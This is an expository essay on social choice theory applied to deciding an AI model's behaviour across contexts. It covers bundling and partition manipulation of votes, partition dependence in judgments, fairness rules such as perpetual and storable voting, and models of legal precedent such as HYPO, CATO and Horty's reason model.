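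Independence is easier to achieve for contexts than for rankings. If the questions have no logical links, a separate majority vote on each meets the basic requirement. For linked questions, Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, describe a weaker condition, which requires only that the group can decide unrelated sets of questions separately and combine the results. Some known non-dictatorial rules meet this condition.

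None of this protects the novices, because Dietrich assumes that everyone has a fixed yes or no answer to every claim. At least four of the ten people would answer differently for novices and experts, and merging the two categories forces them to give one answer for both.

### Bundling issues

*Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) studies mergers of this kind. A chair divides a set of issues into bundles, and a committee votes on each bundle as a whole. Members vote yes if they support at least half the issues in the bundle. If each issue is whether to be blunt in one context, each bundle is a category of contexts, and each person votes once per category instead of once per context. Ostrogorski's paradox is a simple case in which bundling reverses every verdict.

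Bundled votes give the chair more power than pooling does. An option needs over half the judgments in a category to win under pooling, but it can win with a quarter of them under bundled voting if half the members each support it on half the issues. If an option has less than a quarter of all judgments, no partition lets it win every issue.

*It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) gives an example in which the organiser of a vote has almost complete control over the result. Thirteen people vote on 21 issues. A majority of 7 to 6 supports each of 11 issues and opposes each of the other 10. The organiser puts the 11 popular issues in one bundle and the 10 unpopular ones in another.

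| | Popular bundle | Unpopular bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 2 people, who like all 11 issues | 10 people, who like 6 of the 10 |
| Opponents | 11 people, who like 5 of the 11 | 3 people, who like none |
| Result | Fails, 11 to 2 | Passes, 10 to 3 |

The outcome is the opposite of what the majority wants on all 21 issues. Gerrymandering uses the same technique, concentrating one side's support in a few districts and spreading the rest too thinly to win. A large margin for or against a bundle doesn't rule out such a reversal either. In another example, seven people unanimously reject a bundle of nine issues, even though a majority supports seven of the issues.

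Bundles that nobody has designed are much less harmful. When opinion on every issue is evenly split and random, Jones and colleagues calculate that voting on one large bundle does slightly more good than harm on average. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average benefit is about

$$\frac{2}{\pi\sqrt{nm}}$$

for $n$ people and $m$ issues, or 0.006 with 101 of each. But an organiser who knew everyone's opinions could obtain the minority's position on almost every issue. Jones and colleagues found this in simulations and in survey data from American voters. Their model assumes that people vote sincerely, care equally about every issue, and judge each one independently of the others.

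### Which partitions are hard to find

Computer scientists have asked whether the difficulty of finding a useful partition could deter manipulation. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began this work in 1992 with a model in which a chair who knows everyone's preferences divides either the voters or the options into two groups. When the chair divides the voters, each group chooses a winner, and all the voters then choose between the two winners. Dividing the options creates preliminary rounds in which only some of the options compete.

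A rule is *immune* if no partition can help the chair, and *vulnerable* if a fast algorithm can always tell whether some partition will. It is *resistant* if this problem is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed partition is easy to check but no known algorithm quickly solves every instance. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) combines its own results with those from 1992. *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections* (Maushagen and Rothe, 2016) adds the veto rule, under which the option with the fewest last places wins. The table shows how hard it is to make a chosen option win.

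| Rule | Dividing the voters | Dividing the options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | Easy if tied winners drop out, hard if they advance | Hard |
| Condorcet (beats every rival) | Hard | Easy |
| Approval (most approvals) | Hard | Easy if tied winners drop out, impossible if they advance |
| Veto (fewest last places) | Easy if tied winners drop out | Hard in a run-off if tied winners drop out |

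Every rule in the table is vulnerable to some kind of partition, and how ties are handled can matter more than which rule is used. Blocking an option can also be easier than electing one. Under the Condorcet and approval rules, the chair can quickly find out whether some division of the voters would stop a particular option from winning.

Under the veto rule, a chair who chooses how to group the voters can make an option win even though almost everyone ranks it last. Suppose 100 people vote on options A, B and C. Ninety-eight rank C last, one ranks A last and one ranks B last. The chair puts the 98 in one group, where A and B tie and both drop out. The other two voters form a second group, where C wins because neither of them ranks it last. C is then the only option in the final.

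Dividing a situation into contexts resembles these elections in that someone divides a whole into parts and each part produces a verdict. But the same people judge every context, no final round follows, and different contexts can keep different answers. Dividing the voters is therefore closer to gerrymandering than to dividing a situation into contexts, and Maushagen and Rothe call it only "remotely related" even to gerrymandering. Bundling issues is a better model for contexts. Alon and colleagues point out that bundling issues becomes a districting problem if voters and issues swap places, so that each district is a bundle of voters.

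Finding a partition that wins every issue for the chair is also NP-complete, but this gives little protection against manipulation because NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances, and a manipulator may face an easy one. Alon and colleagues assume that each member agrees with the chair on each issue independently with probability $p$. If $p$ is at least one-half and there are many issues, a partition that wins all of them almost always exists, and a fast algorithm finds it. If $p$ is below one-half and the committee isn't tiny compared with the number of issues, the chair almost certainly can't win any.

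At exactly one-half, the chair would lose about half the issues in separate votes. The algorithm takes issues that would lose narrowly, groups them in threes and keeps the groups that pass. It then puts all the remaining issues in one large bundle, which should pass because the earlier groups removed more opposition than support. The survey results of Jones and colleagues suggest that the danger doesn't depend on treating opinions as independent coin flips, which real opinions aren't.

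Many practical problems are also small enough for a computer to try every partition. Ten contexts, for example, can be divided into categories in 115,975 ways. If the group pools its judgments, the rule about adding up margins gives the best partition without any search. A manipulator's main obstacle is usually a lack of information, since these models assume that the chair knows how everyone will vote. A developer with detailed preference data may come close to knowing that.

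### When the categories change people's answers

Experiments suggest that people's opinions often change with the categories they are shown, although we have treated those opinions as fixed so far. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, asked people to assign probabilities to lists of possible events. People leaned towards giving every event on the list the same probability, so their answers depended on how the list divided the possibilities, an effect called *partition dependence*.

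The way the ranges were divided affected even specialists' estimates. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe a study of members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study methods for making such judgments. The members estimated the probability that the society's membership in five years would fall in each of five ranges. Half of them saw one range above 1,000, and the other half saw four. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

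The way categories are drawn affects people's estimates less when they know more about the subject. Business students estimated the chance that a stock index would end the year at 4,000 or below. For Jakarta's index, which they knew almost nothing about, the median estimate was 25% when one of the four listed ranges covered this outcome and 75% when three did, exactly as if each range were equally likely. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%.

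*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a mixture of a person's evidence and an equal-chances starting point. In a simple version,

$$\text{stated probability} = \lambda \times \text{equal share} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{underlying belief}.$$

For the Decision Analysis Society, the equal shares were 20% and 80%, so $\lambda$ is (27 − 12)/(80 − 20), or 0.25, and the underlying belief is about 9%. For the NASDAQ, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the belief is 25%. For Jakarta, $\lambda$ is 1, which leaves no sign of any underlying belief. These estimates are rough because they treat the medians of different groups as if they came from one person.

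Splitting an item on a list can also increase the total weight people give it. In a 1988 experiment that Fox and colleagues recount, business students weighted the features of possible jobs. Job security got a weight of 0.30 as a single item. When the researchers split it into the stability of the firm and the security of the person's own position, the two parts got 0.20 and 0.24, or 0.44 together. If people assign weights to contexts before a group pools its judgments, an organiser could probably raise the total weight of code review by listing several kinds of it.

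It is less clear that categories change people's choices. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four related studies with 603 Americans. One question asked for the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the week. The median answer was 15% when the wording suggested seven possible days, and about 24% when it suggested only two outcomes, that Sunday would or wouldn't be hotter than the rest. Most of the effects on probabilities reappeared but were generally smaller than in the original studies. The wording made no clear difference, however, when people chose between a guaranteed $10 and a chance of $50. The evidence therefore gives more reason to distrust weights than to distrust simple votes for bluntness or gentleness.

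### Defences

Since almost no rule is immune to this manipulation, a group has to limit what the organisers can do. Capping the number of questions achieves little, because Dietrich's theorem allows exceptions only for nested agendas and those with at most two questions, and the bank's chair needed only two questions to reverse the verdict on inflation.

A simple precaution is to fix the categories before anyone sees the votes. This stops the organisers from merging novices with experts after noticing that the merger would change the result. But they may still be able to predict the votes, as the bank's chair did. The group will also have to revise its categories when new kinds of case appear. If each revision applies only to later votes, organisers can't use it to reinterpret judgments people have already given.

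The group can also have outsiders who don't benefit from the result draw the categories, sorting descriptions of cases without learning which options the group will vote on. This makes deliberate manipulation harder, but outsiders may not know enough to see why novices and experts differ, and whoever appoints them may choose people with convenient views. Letting participants demand a separate vote on any part of a category would address manipulation more directly. Legislatures call a similar procedure *division of the question*. The six people who want gentle reviews for novices could use it to undo the merger. The group would still need to limit these requests, since very small contexts give unreliable results.

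Where people assign weights to contexts, organisers can collect the weights under two different lists of contexts. If code review gets much more total weight when the list divides it by programming language, the weights partly reflect how the list is divided. The mixture formula can then give a rough correction if the bias is about the same under both lists.

Organisers can also recompute the result under other partitions. The table shows the results for novices, experts and grief, using pooled votes within each category and the earlier 9 to 1 vote for gentleness in grief.

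| Partition | Novices | Experts | Grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | Gentle | Blunt | Gentle |
| Novices with experts | Blunt | Blunt | Gentle |
| Novices with grief | Gentle | Blunt | Gentle |
| Experts with grief | Gentle | Gentle | Gentle |
| All together | Gentle | Gentle | Gentle |

The result for grief is gentleness under every partition. Novices get gentle reviews in four of the five rows, but the exception is the merger that organisers are most likely to propose, so the count is misleading. Few people would defend a category that combined expert code review with grief. If the group sets aside mergers like that, it can see that the main dispute is whether a programmer's experience should affect the review. It can check this only if the original survey asked about novices and experts separately.

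## Fairness across contexts

Even with honest organisers and sensible categories, deciding each context separately can leave the same people losing every time. Suppose an assistant serves ten contexts. Six of the ten people want it to be blunt in all of them, and the other four want it to be gentle in all of them. If the group votes on each context separately, bluntness wins ten times by 6 to 4. Pooling the votes doesn't help the four, because bluntness still wins by 60 to 40. If the group had split 6 to 4 along unrelated lines in each context, each person would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all ten.

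People may also care more about some contexts than others. Suppose four of the contexts are personal, such as grief and illness, and six concern work. The four people who want gentleness each value getting their way at 4 points in a personal context and 1 point in a work context. The six who want bluntness each value it at 1 point in a personal context and 3 points in a work context. Each person's points add up to 22 across the ten contexts.

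| Rule | Blunt contexts | Gentle contexts | Value to each of the six | Value to each of the four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority in each context | 10 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 132 |
| Four contexts, drawn by lot, go to the minority | 6 | 4 | 13.2 on average | 8.8 on average | 114.4 |
| Everyone divides 22 points between contexts | 6 | 4 | 18 | 16 | 172 |

The lottery gives each side a share of the contexts proportional to its size, but it lowers the total because it takes contexts from the larger side regardless of how much anyone cares about them. Dividing points raises the total. If people divide their points according to their real values, gentleness gets 16 points to 6 in each personal context, and bluntness gets 18 to 4 in each work context.

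But people may not divide their points honestly. If the six knew the four's plans, they could win every context by putting 17 points on each personal context and 5 on each work context, which would use only 98 of their 132 points. The four could then move their points to contexts where they could outscore the six.

### Fair shares when all the contexts are known

Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, studied groups that settle several issues at once and know how much each person values each option. They start from *proportionality*, which entitles each of $n$ people to at least $1/n$ of what they would get if they decided everything:

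$$\text{Prop}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t u_i^{\max}(t),$$

where $u_i^{\max}(t)$ is the most that person $i$ could get from issue $t$. In the example, everyone's share is 2.2 points. A single personal context is worth 4 points to each of the four, so one gentle context out of ten would be enough. The standard protects individuals and gives no extra claim to people who agree with each other. If each of the ten people controlled one context, the four would control four between them, and each would benefit from all four.

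Proportionality is sometimes impossible, for example when two people disagree about a single issue. Conitzer and colleagues therefore propose three weaker standards:

- *Proportionality up to one issue* requires that each person would reach their share if the group changed one issue in their favour. Majority voting passes this test in the example, although the four get nothing, because changing one personal context would give each of them 4 points.
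- The *round robin share* imagines that people take turns settling one issue each. It guarantees what the last person in the order would get if the issues settled by others were worth nothing to them. With ten people and ten contexts, this is the value of a person's least important context, or 1 point. Majority voting fails this test.
- The *pessimistic proportional share* lets each person decide an equal number of issues, rounded down, but assumes these are the ones they value least. Here it is also 1 point.

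The *maximum Nash welfare* rule chooses the outcome with the largest product of everyone's total values. If all ten people cared equally about every context, making $k$ contexts gentle would give a product of

$$(10-k)^6\,k^4,$$

which is largest at $k = 4$. With the values in the table, the rule makes exactly the four personal contexts gentle. Multiplying one person's values by a constant multiplies every product by the same amount, so the rule doesn't require anyone to compare how strongly different people feel.

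Conitzer and colleagues prove that the rule always achieves proportionality up to one issue. It is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. But it guarantees only $1/n$ of the round robin share. Taking turns satisfies all three weaker standards but can miss good compromises. Suppose two people face two issues. On each issue, each person's favourite option is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other, and a compromise is worth 2/3 to both. Taking turns would give each person 1, while choosing both compromises would give each of them 4/3.

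### Decisions that arrive one at a time

A group may have to settle some contexts before it knows what others will come up. Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, proposed rules for such sequences, which give more weight to people who have lost in the past. In one of them, *Perpetual PAV*, the weight of someone who has got their way $s$ times is

$$\frac{1}{s+1}.$$

The option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. In the example, bluntness wins the first context by 6 to 4. The weight of each of its six supporters then falls to one-half, so gentleness wins the second context by 4 to 3. After ten contexts, the assistant is blunt in six and gentle in four.

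An organiser can exploit this rule by adding decisions that nobody disputes. If the group makes two unanimous decisions after the first context, the six have won three times and the four twice. Bluntness then wins the next contested context by 6/4 to 4/3, or 1.5 to 1.33, and the four wait longer for their turn.

Lackner looks for rules under which unanimous decisions don't affect later outcomes, wins are divided proportionally when people's views stay fixed, and there is a limit on how long anyone can keep losing. *Perpetual Consensus* is meant to do all three. After each decision, everyone's weight rises by 1, and the winners lose a total weight of $n$, the number of voters, split equally among them. Voters whose weight is zero or negative don't count in the decision and are exempt from this loss. If the ten people start with weights of 1, the results are blunt, gentle, blunt, gentle, blunt,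 after which all the weights are back at 1 and the pattern repeats.

Lackner states that unanimous decisions never affect this rule, but the example contradicts that. After four contexts, the six each have a weight of 5/3 and the four each have a weight of 0. If a unanimous decision comes next, the rule deducts weight only from the six, and everyone's weight becomes 1. As a result, the sixth contested context goes to gentleness instead of bluntness.

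Limits on losing streaks may be too loose to help. Under *Perpetual Reset*, a person's weight grows by 1 with each loss and returns to 1 after a win, so nobody can lose more than $2n-3$ times in a row. For ten people that is 17 losses, but the assistant serves only ten contexts, so the limit doesn't rule out someone losing in all of them. Lackner and Maly (2021), in a follow-up also titled *Perpetual Voting*, point out that having people take turns deciding alone gives the best possible limit, though each decision then ignores everyone else.

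No rule can guarantee everyone a number of wins that reflects how many people agree with them. Suppose eight people hold the eight possible combinations of views on three yes-or-no questions. On each question, half the group holds each person's view, but whatever the group decides, one person holds the opposite view on all three questions and loses every one.

### Storable votes

Perpetual voting rules track who has won but not how much each decision mattered to each voter. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed *storable votes* in 2005 to let people express this. In a later version, each person has one regular vote per decision and a stock of bonus votes, and can add any number of their remaining bonus votes to the regular one.

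Suppose each of the ten people has ten bonus votes to use across the ten contexts. If the six spread theirs evenly, they cast 12 votes in each context. The four can cast 13 in a context by adding nine bonus votes to their four regular ones, and they have 40 bonus votes, enough to do this in four contexts. A minority has less power when there are few decisions. With two decisions and two bonus votes per person, a majority more than 1.5 times the size of the minority can win both by spreading its votes evenly.

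Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, tested the two-decision version on students, mostly in committees of five. Three members always opposed the other two, so the minority would have won nothing under ordinary majority voting. When members of the same side had the same amount of money at stake, the minority won 22% to 26% of decisions. Each minority member earned 32% to 44% as much from the decisions as a majority member. When stakes varied within each side, the minority in these committees won about 15%.

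The experimenters measured how much of the possible improvement in total earnings over random decisions each committee achieved. Compared with majority voting, storable votes raised this share by about 2 percentage points when members of a side had the same stakes but lowered it by about 10 when their stakes varied. The results therefore support storable votes more strongly as a way to help minorities than as a way to raise total earnings.

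Storable votes can work even when voters don't follow the optimal strategy. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, found that students rarely followed it, but nearly all cast more votes when they had more at stake. That was enough for total earnings to closely match the theory's predictions.

### Trading votes

People could instead trade votes, supporting someone else's position in one context in return for support in another. This can't help the four, because the six already win every vote and have no reason to trade.

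When majorities shift between contexts, trading votes can leave everyone worse off. William Riker and Steven Brams described this *paradox of vote trading* in 1973. Suppose three people face six contexts, and each pair makes one trade covering two of them. In each trade, both partners win a context worth 3 points to them and give up one worth 1 point, a net gain of 2. The third person loses both contexts, each worth 3 points to them. After all three trades, each person has gained 4 points from their own two trades and lost 6 from the other, a net loss of 2.

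| Trades made | Value to each person |
|---|---|
| None | 8, 8, 8 |
| One pair trades | 10, 10, 2 |
| All three pairs trade | 6, 6, 6 |

Each person gains 4 points from their two trades but loses 6 from the trade between the other two. Refusing to trade doesn't help, because someone who refuses while the others trade ends up with 2 points. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can also occur when decisions must be unanimous.

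Trading votes can be beneficial overall, since the partners may gain more than outsiders lose. But Casella and Macé (2020) survey the research in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and conclude that vote trading and vote markets are typically inefficient. They report more encouraging results for systems such as storable votes, in which people move only their own votes between decisions.

### When one context depends on another

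The examples so far assume that people can judge each context without knowing what happens in the others. Suppose thirteen people decide whether an assistant should suggest seeing a doctor when users mention stress, grief or insomnia. The same users often mention all three, so most of the thirteen want the suggestion in only one of these contexts.

| Where the suggestion should appear | Supporters |
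|---|---|
| All three contexts | 1 |
| Stress and grief only | 1 |
| Stress and insomnia only | 1 |
| Grief and insomnia only | 1 |
| Stress only | 3 |
| Grief only | 3 |
| Insomnia only | 3 |
| Nowhere | 0 |

In each context, six people want the suggestion and seven don't, so separate votes remove it everywhere, which is the one combination that nobody supports. Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker called this the *paradox of multiple elections* in 1998. It differs from majority reversals between levels because the problem comes partly from the questions voters are asked. Someone who wants the suggestion only under stress would probably accept it under grief if the alternative were having it nowhere, but they can't express that in a separate vote on grief.

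The group could vote on whole combinations, but their number doubles with each extra context. It could also vote on the contexts in order and announce each result before the next vote. If stress comes first, the suggestion fails there by 7 to 6. The three people who wanted it only under stress can then support it under grief, where it passes by 9 to 4. If grief comes first, the suggestion passes under stress instead, by the same reasoning, so whoever sets the order can decide the result.

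### Does compensation require linking unrelated contexts?

When contexts don't depend on each other, it seems reasonable to decide them separately. *Agenda separability*, the weaker form of independence that Lang and colleagues proposed, requires exactly this. For a rule $R$ that returns one set of answers,

$$R(P) = R(P_1) \cup R(P_2),$$

where $P$ contains everyone's judgments on all the questions, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ contain their judgments on two logically independent parts.

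A rule that compensates losers generally has to violate this condition. If the ten contexts are independent, a separable rule must decide each one as it would if it were the only context. The same people are divided 6 to 4 in each, so if such a rule treats contexts alike and follows the majority in one, it must follow the majority in all ten.

A group can keep separability by reserving particular contexts for the minority in advance, but then it no longer treats contexts alike. It could also hold a separate lottery in each context that gives gentleness a 40% chance. The four would win four contexts on average, but they would win exactly four only 25% of the time and fewer than two about 5% of the time.

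Other rules are not separable and may overcompensate. One rule that Lang and colleagues show is not separable minimises the largest number of disagreements any person has with the result. In the example, it makes five contexts blunt and five gentle, and it would do the same if only one person wanted gentleness and nine wanted bluntness.

Without separability, people also have a reason to misreport their views. Suppose all ten people want gentleness in conversations about grief, but the four who also want gentleness everywhere else pretend to want bluntness in conversations about grief. Gentleness still wins by 6 to 4. Under Perpetual PAV, the four now appear to have lost, so they win the next context by 4 to 3. If they had voted honestly, they would have lost it by 3 to 2. Lackner calls this the *freerider effect*.

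### Counting contexts

If fairness means winning a proportional number of contexts, whether an outcome is fair depends on how the group divides them. Suppose the four have won code review and three other contexts, which is exactly 40% of ten. Someone then splits code review into five contexts, one per programming language. The four have now won 8 of 14 contexts, or 57%, and the six can claim that they are due two more. If the six had won code review and the four had won four other contexts, the same split would leave the four with 4 of 14, or 29%, and they could claim more. Each side can gain from splitting contexts that the other side has won, which gives both another motive to manipulate categories.

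Weighting contexts by how common they are solves part of the problem, because splitting a context then leaves the totals unchanged when scores are added. Splitting also leaves proportionality unchanged if each person's values for the parts add up to their value for the whole.

Some fairness standards depend on the number of contexts, even when the values of a context's parts add up to the value of the whole. Suppose two people disagree about two contexts, each worth 6 points to both. Each person's proportional share is 6, and so is their round robin share. If one context splits into three parts worth 2 points each, the proportional share is still 6, but the round robin share falls to 4. Splitting can also change whether an outcome satisfies proportionality up to one issue. If one person wins both original contexts, the outcome satisfies this standard because the other person could reach their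 share by winning one of them. If both contexts split into three such parts and the same person wins them all, the outcome fails because winning one part would give the other person only 2 points.

Storable votes have a similar problem, because people get one regular vote per context. If the six spend no bonus votes on code review, the four need three bonus votes to win it by 7 to 6. If code review is split into five contexts, the four need fifteen bonus votes to win them all. Drawing all votes from one fixed budget avoids this, as long as people can divide their votes as finely as the contexts are divided.

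Frequency is also a poor measure of importance. If the four won all six work contexts, they would have 60% of the contexts but only 6 of the 22 points they care about. Weights based on importance would correct this, but people would have to report them and could exaggerate. The earlier experiment on job security also suggests that splitting a context could raise its total reported weight even if everyone were sincere.

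### The case against compensation

Compensation can make an answer worse in one context to make up for decisions in another. If the four win code review because they lost elsewhere, a programmer may get a vague review for reasons that have nothing to do with code. Compensation works best when the same people are affected by all the decisions, as in Lackner's example of friends who have dinner together every week and take turns choosing French or Indian food. But an assistant's users may encounter only one of its contexts, and a programmer who never asks about grief gains nothing from how the assistant handles it.

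The objection is stronger when people are judging what is true or what will help someone else. Suppose a question has two equally plausible answers, one of them right, and each of the ten people independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. After a 6 to 4 vote, the probability that the majority is right is

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 69\%.$$

Giving the minority its turn would mean choosing an answer that is probably wrong. But when the same six people oppose the same four in every context, the two groups are more likely to differ in their values than to be making independent mistakes. The size of the majority is then weaker evidence that its answer is right, and the case for compensating the minority is stronger.

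Lackner similarly limits the proposal, noting that guaranteeing everyone influence may be unsuitable for high-stakes political decisions, especially when some people hold extremist views that harm society. A group could compensate people only in contexts where both answers are acceptable, and decide matters such as medical safety separately. It could also look for better options before taking turns. For example, if both sides would accept a code review that states every fault plainly but without harshness, neither needs compensation for losing the decision about how to review code.

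## Deciding new cases from old ones: legal precedent

Voting context by context requires a list of contexts before anyone votes. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States can start without one. They decide the disputes people bring to them, give reasons, and treat each decision as a *precedent* that constrains later courts. Categories of cases emerge as decisions accumulate.

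A precedent carries more authority than an answer in a survey. People can usually change their minds about their past choices. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains, a court that can't overrule a precedent has to follow it, even if it thinks the earlier court made a mistake. This duty covers only cases that are the same in all relevant respects, so courts still have to decide which differences matter.

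### Cases as lists of factors

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law made this problem more precise by describing each case as a list of *factors*, facts that count in favour of one side. In the 1980s, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about trade secrets in this way. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) illustrates the approach with three real disputes.

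| | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yokana* | Ex-employee brought tools to the defendant | Outsiders knew the secret; product could be reverse-engineered | Defendant |
| *American Precision* | Ex-employee brought tools; defendant knew the information was confidential | Product could be reverse-engineered | Plaintiff |
| *Mason* | Plaintiff took security measures; product was unique; defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff revealed the secret in negotiations; product could be reverse-engineered | To be decided |

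HYPO generates an argument in three steps. The defendant in *Mason* cites *Yokana*, where the product could also be reverse-engineered and the defendant won. The plaintiff replies that outsiders already knew the secret in *Yokana*, and that Mason had protected his. The plaintiff then cites a counterexample, *American Precision*, where the plaintiff won and which shares two factors with *Mason*, while *Yokana* shares only one. The program produces the best arguments for both sides and leaves the verdict to a person.

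Ashley and Vincent Aleven developed a successor, CATO, in the 1990s to teach law students to argue from cases. It has 26 factors and records why each one matters, which lets a student argue that a difference between two cases is important or unimportant. For example, bribery and deception are different factors, but both suggest that the defendant used improper means, so a lawyer can argue that the difference is unimportant.

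Both programs assume that a factor always favours the same side, which a particularist like Dancy would deny.

### What a precedent requires

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, defines a case as a triple

$$c = \langle X, R, s\rangle,$$

where $X$ is the set of factors present, $s$ is the winning side, and $R$ is the reason the court gave, which serves as the rule of the case. The reason has to consist of factors in $X$ that favour the winner. Let $X^s$ be the factors in $X$ that favour the winner, and $X^{\bar s}$ those that favour the loser.

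Under the *result model*, only the facts and the outcome matter. A new case $Y$ must have the same winner if it is at least as strong for that side:

$$X^s \subseteq Y^s \quad\text{and}\quad Y^{\bar s} \subseteq X^{\bar s}.$$

The new case must contain every factor that favoured the winner, and the losing side must have no factor that it lacked before.

Under the *reason model*, which John Horty developed from a proposal by Grant Lamond, the court's reason matters too. By deciding for $s$ because of $R$, the court ranks $R$ above every reason the losing side had. Formally, the case gives reason $V$ priority over reason $U$, written $U <_c V$, whenever

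$$U \subseteq X^{\bar s} \quad\text{and}\quad R \subseteq V,$$

where $V$ contains only factors that favour the winner. A later court may decide as it likes, provided that its decision doesn't reverse a priority that an earlier case has set.

Mullins illustrates the models with invented disputes about whether an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry an animal. "Restrained" means on a leash or in a cage.

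| | For the passenger | For the airline | Court's reason | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile | Restrained | Safety risk | Safety risk | Airline |
| First dog | Restrained; assistance animal | Safety risk | Assistance animal | Passenger |
| Second dog | Assistance animal | Safety risk | | To be decided |

In the crocodile case, safety risk outweighed restraint, and in the first dog's case, being an assistance animal outweighed safety risk. The airline's only argument against the second dog is the safety risk. Under the reason model, the passenger must win, because a ruling for the airline would place that risk above being an assistance animal and so contradict the first dog's case.

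Under the result model, the court can decide either way. The second dog is unrestrained, so its owner has a weaker argument than the first dog's owner had. But the second dog is an assistance animal, which the crocodile wasn't, so the airline also has a weaker argument than it had against the crocodile. The first dog's case creates a category of assistance animals under the reason model, but only a category of *restrained* assistance animals under the result model.

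The two models coincide if every court relies on all the factors that favour the winner. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) therefore treats the result model as a special case of the reason model.

Horty argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that we should see courts as building a shared priority ordering of reasons piece by piece, rather than as making and amending rules. This combines the values of many people, but unlike in a vote, the first court to compare two reasons settles their order for later courts, no matter how many later judges would have ranked them the other way.

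### Distinguishing

A court can decline to follow a precedent by *distinguishing* it, which means pointing to a relevant difference in the new case. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustee wrongly gives away property held for someone else, and a court orders the recipient to return it because they paid nothing for it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let this recipient keep it.

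The later ruling must keep all the conditions in the earlier ruling, add to them, and be compatible with the earlier result. Even a lower court with no power to overrule a precedent can distinguish it. This makes more sense if a precedent is a judgment about the reasons present in one case than if it is a rule, because a new reason raises a question that the earlier court never answered. If precedents were rules, lower courts that distinguished them would be rewriting the rules of higher courts.

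Distinguishing cases narrows categories over time. "Recipients who paid nothing" becomes "recipients who paid nothing and haven't relied on the gift", and a third case might narrow it again. The result resembles a default policy with exceptions, but each exception comes from an actual dispute.

Although the old category shrinks, later courts have less freedom. The court in the first dog's case distinguished the crocodile's case by adding a factor, and its decision also set a new priority. Under the reason model, a court with only the crocodile's case as precedent could have decided the second dog's case either way. After the first dog's case, it had to decide for the passenger.

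### Can a court always find a difference?

Larry Alexander argued in 1989 that such accounts leave precedents with little force. Because no two cases are identical, a court that dislikes a precedent can look for some difference and decide as it wishes.

*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) notes that 26 factors allow $2^{26}$ combinations, about 67 million, which makes it too easy to escape a precedent. In CATO, 13 factors favour each side. Under the result model, *Yokana* controls only the combinations that contain both of its factors for the defendant and no factor for the plaintiff except, possibly, the tools. That leaves 12 factors free to vary, so *Yokana* controls $2^{12}$ combinations, or one in 16,384. If the court had relied only on reverse engineering, the reason model would double that share to one in 8,192. Because some combinations occur more often than others, a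 precedent may control a larger share of real disputes.

The same work proposes applying precedents to separate issues, such as whether the information was secret and whether the defendant obtained it improperly. No issue in its trade-secrets model depends on more than five factors or sub-issues, so at most 32 precedents would settle each issue, and fewer than 150 would settle them all. However, the doctrinal paradox can arise if several judges vote on the issues.

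Lamond replies to Alexander that courts must treat the precedent as correctly decided, even if they disagree with it. A difference in the new case counts only if it gives a better argument against the earlier result than the earlier facts did. A judge who thinks the recipient of trust property should always keep it can't distinguish the precedent just because the new case involves land instead of money. The judge would have to explain why land makes the recipient's claim stronger.

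Alexander doubts that courts can generally make such comparisons. A judge who thinks the earlier decision was wrong has to estimate how much a new fact would matter if that decision had been right, and two judges could easily disagree about the estimate.

Horty's model gives a more definite test: a court can distinguish a precedent only by relying on a new factor that favours the side that lost the earlier case. The airline can't distinguish the first dog's case merely because the second dog is unrestrained, since that removes a factor for the passenger without adding one for the airline. Horty regards distinguishing on that ground as overruling the precedent in disguise.

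But the airline could describe the missing leash as a new factor, "unrestrained", which favours its side. Mullins finds this plausible for the dog but not in general. In a trade-secrets case, for example, bribing an employee counts against the defendant, but the absence of a bribe doesn't count in the defendant's favour. Horty's test therefore constrains courts only once they have agreed on a list of factors. A court that can add factors freely can avoid almost any precedent, so part of Alexander's objection still holds.

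Courts also narrow precedents by rewriting the reason for the earlier decision. Mullins describes how the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited a doctrine that prevented employees from holding their employer liable for injuries caused by fellow employees. The court reinterpreted the earlier cases as covering only employees engaged in the same activity.

This practice removes priorities, unlike distinguishing. A court could say that the first dog won because it was a *restrained* assistance animal, and the precedent would no longer control the second dog's case. If courts rewrote every precedent as narrowly as its facts allow, the reason model would become the result model.

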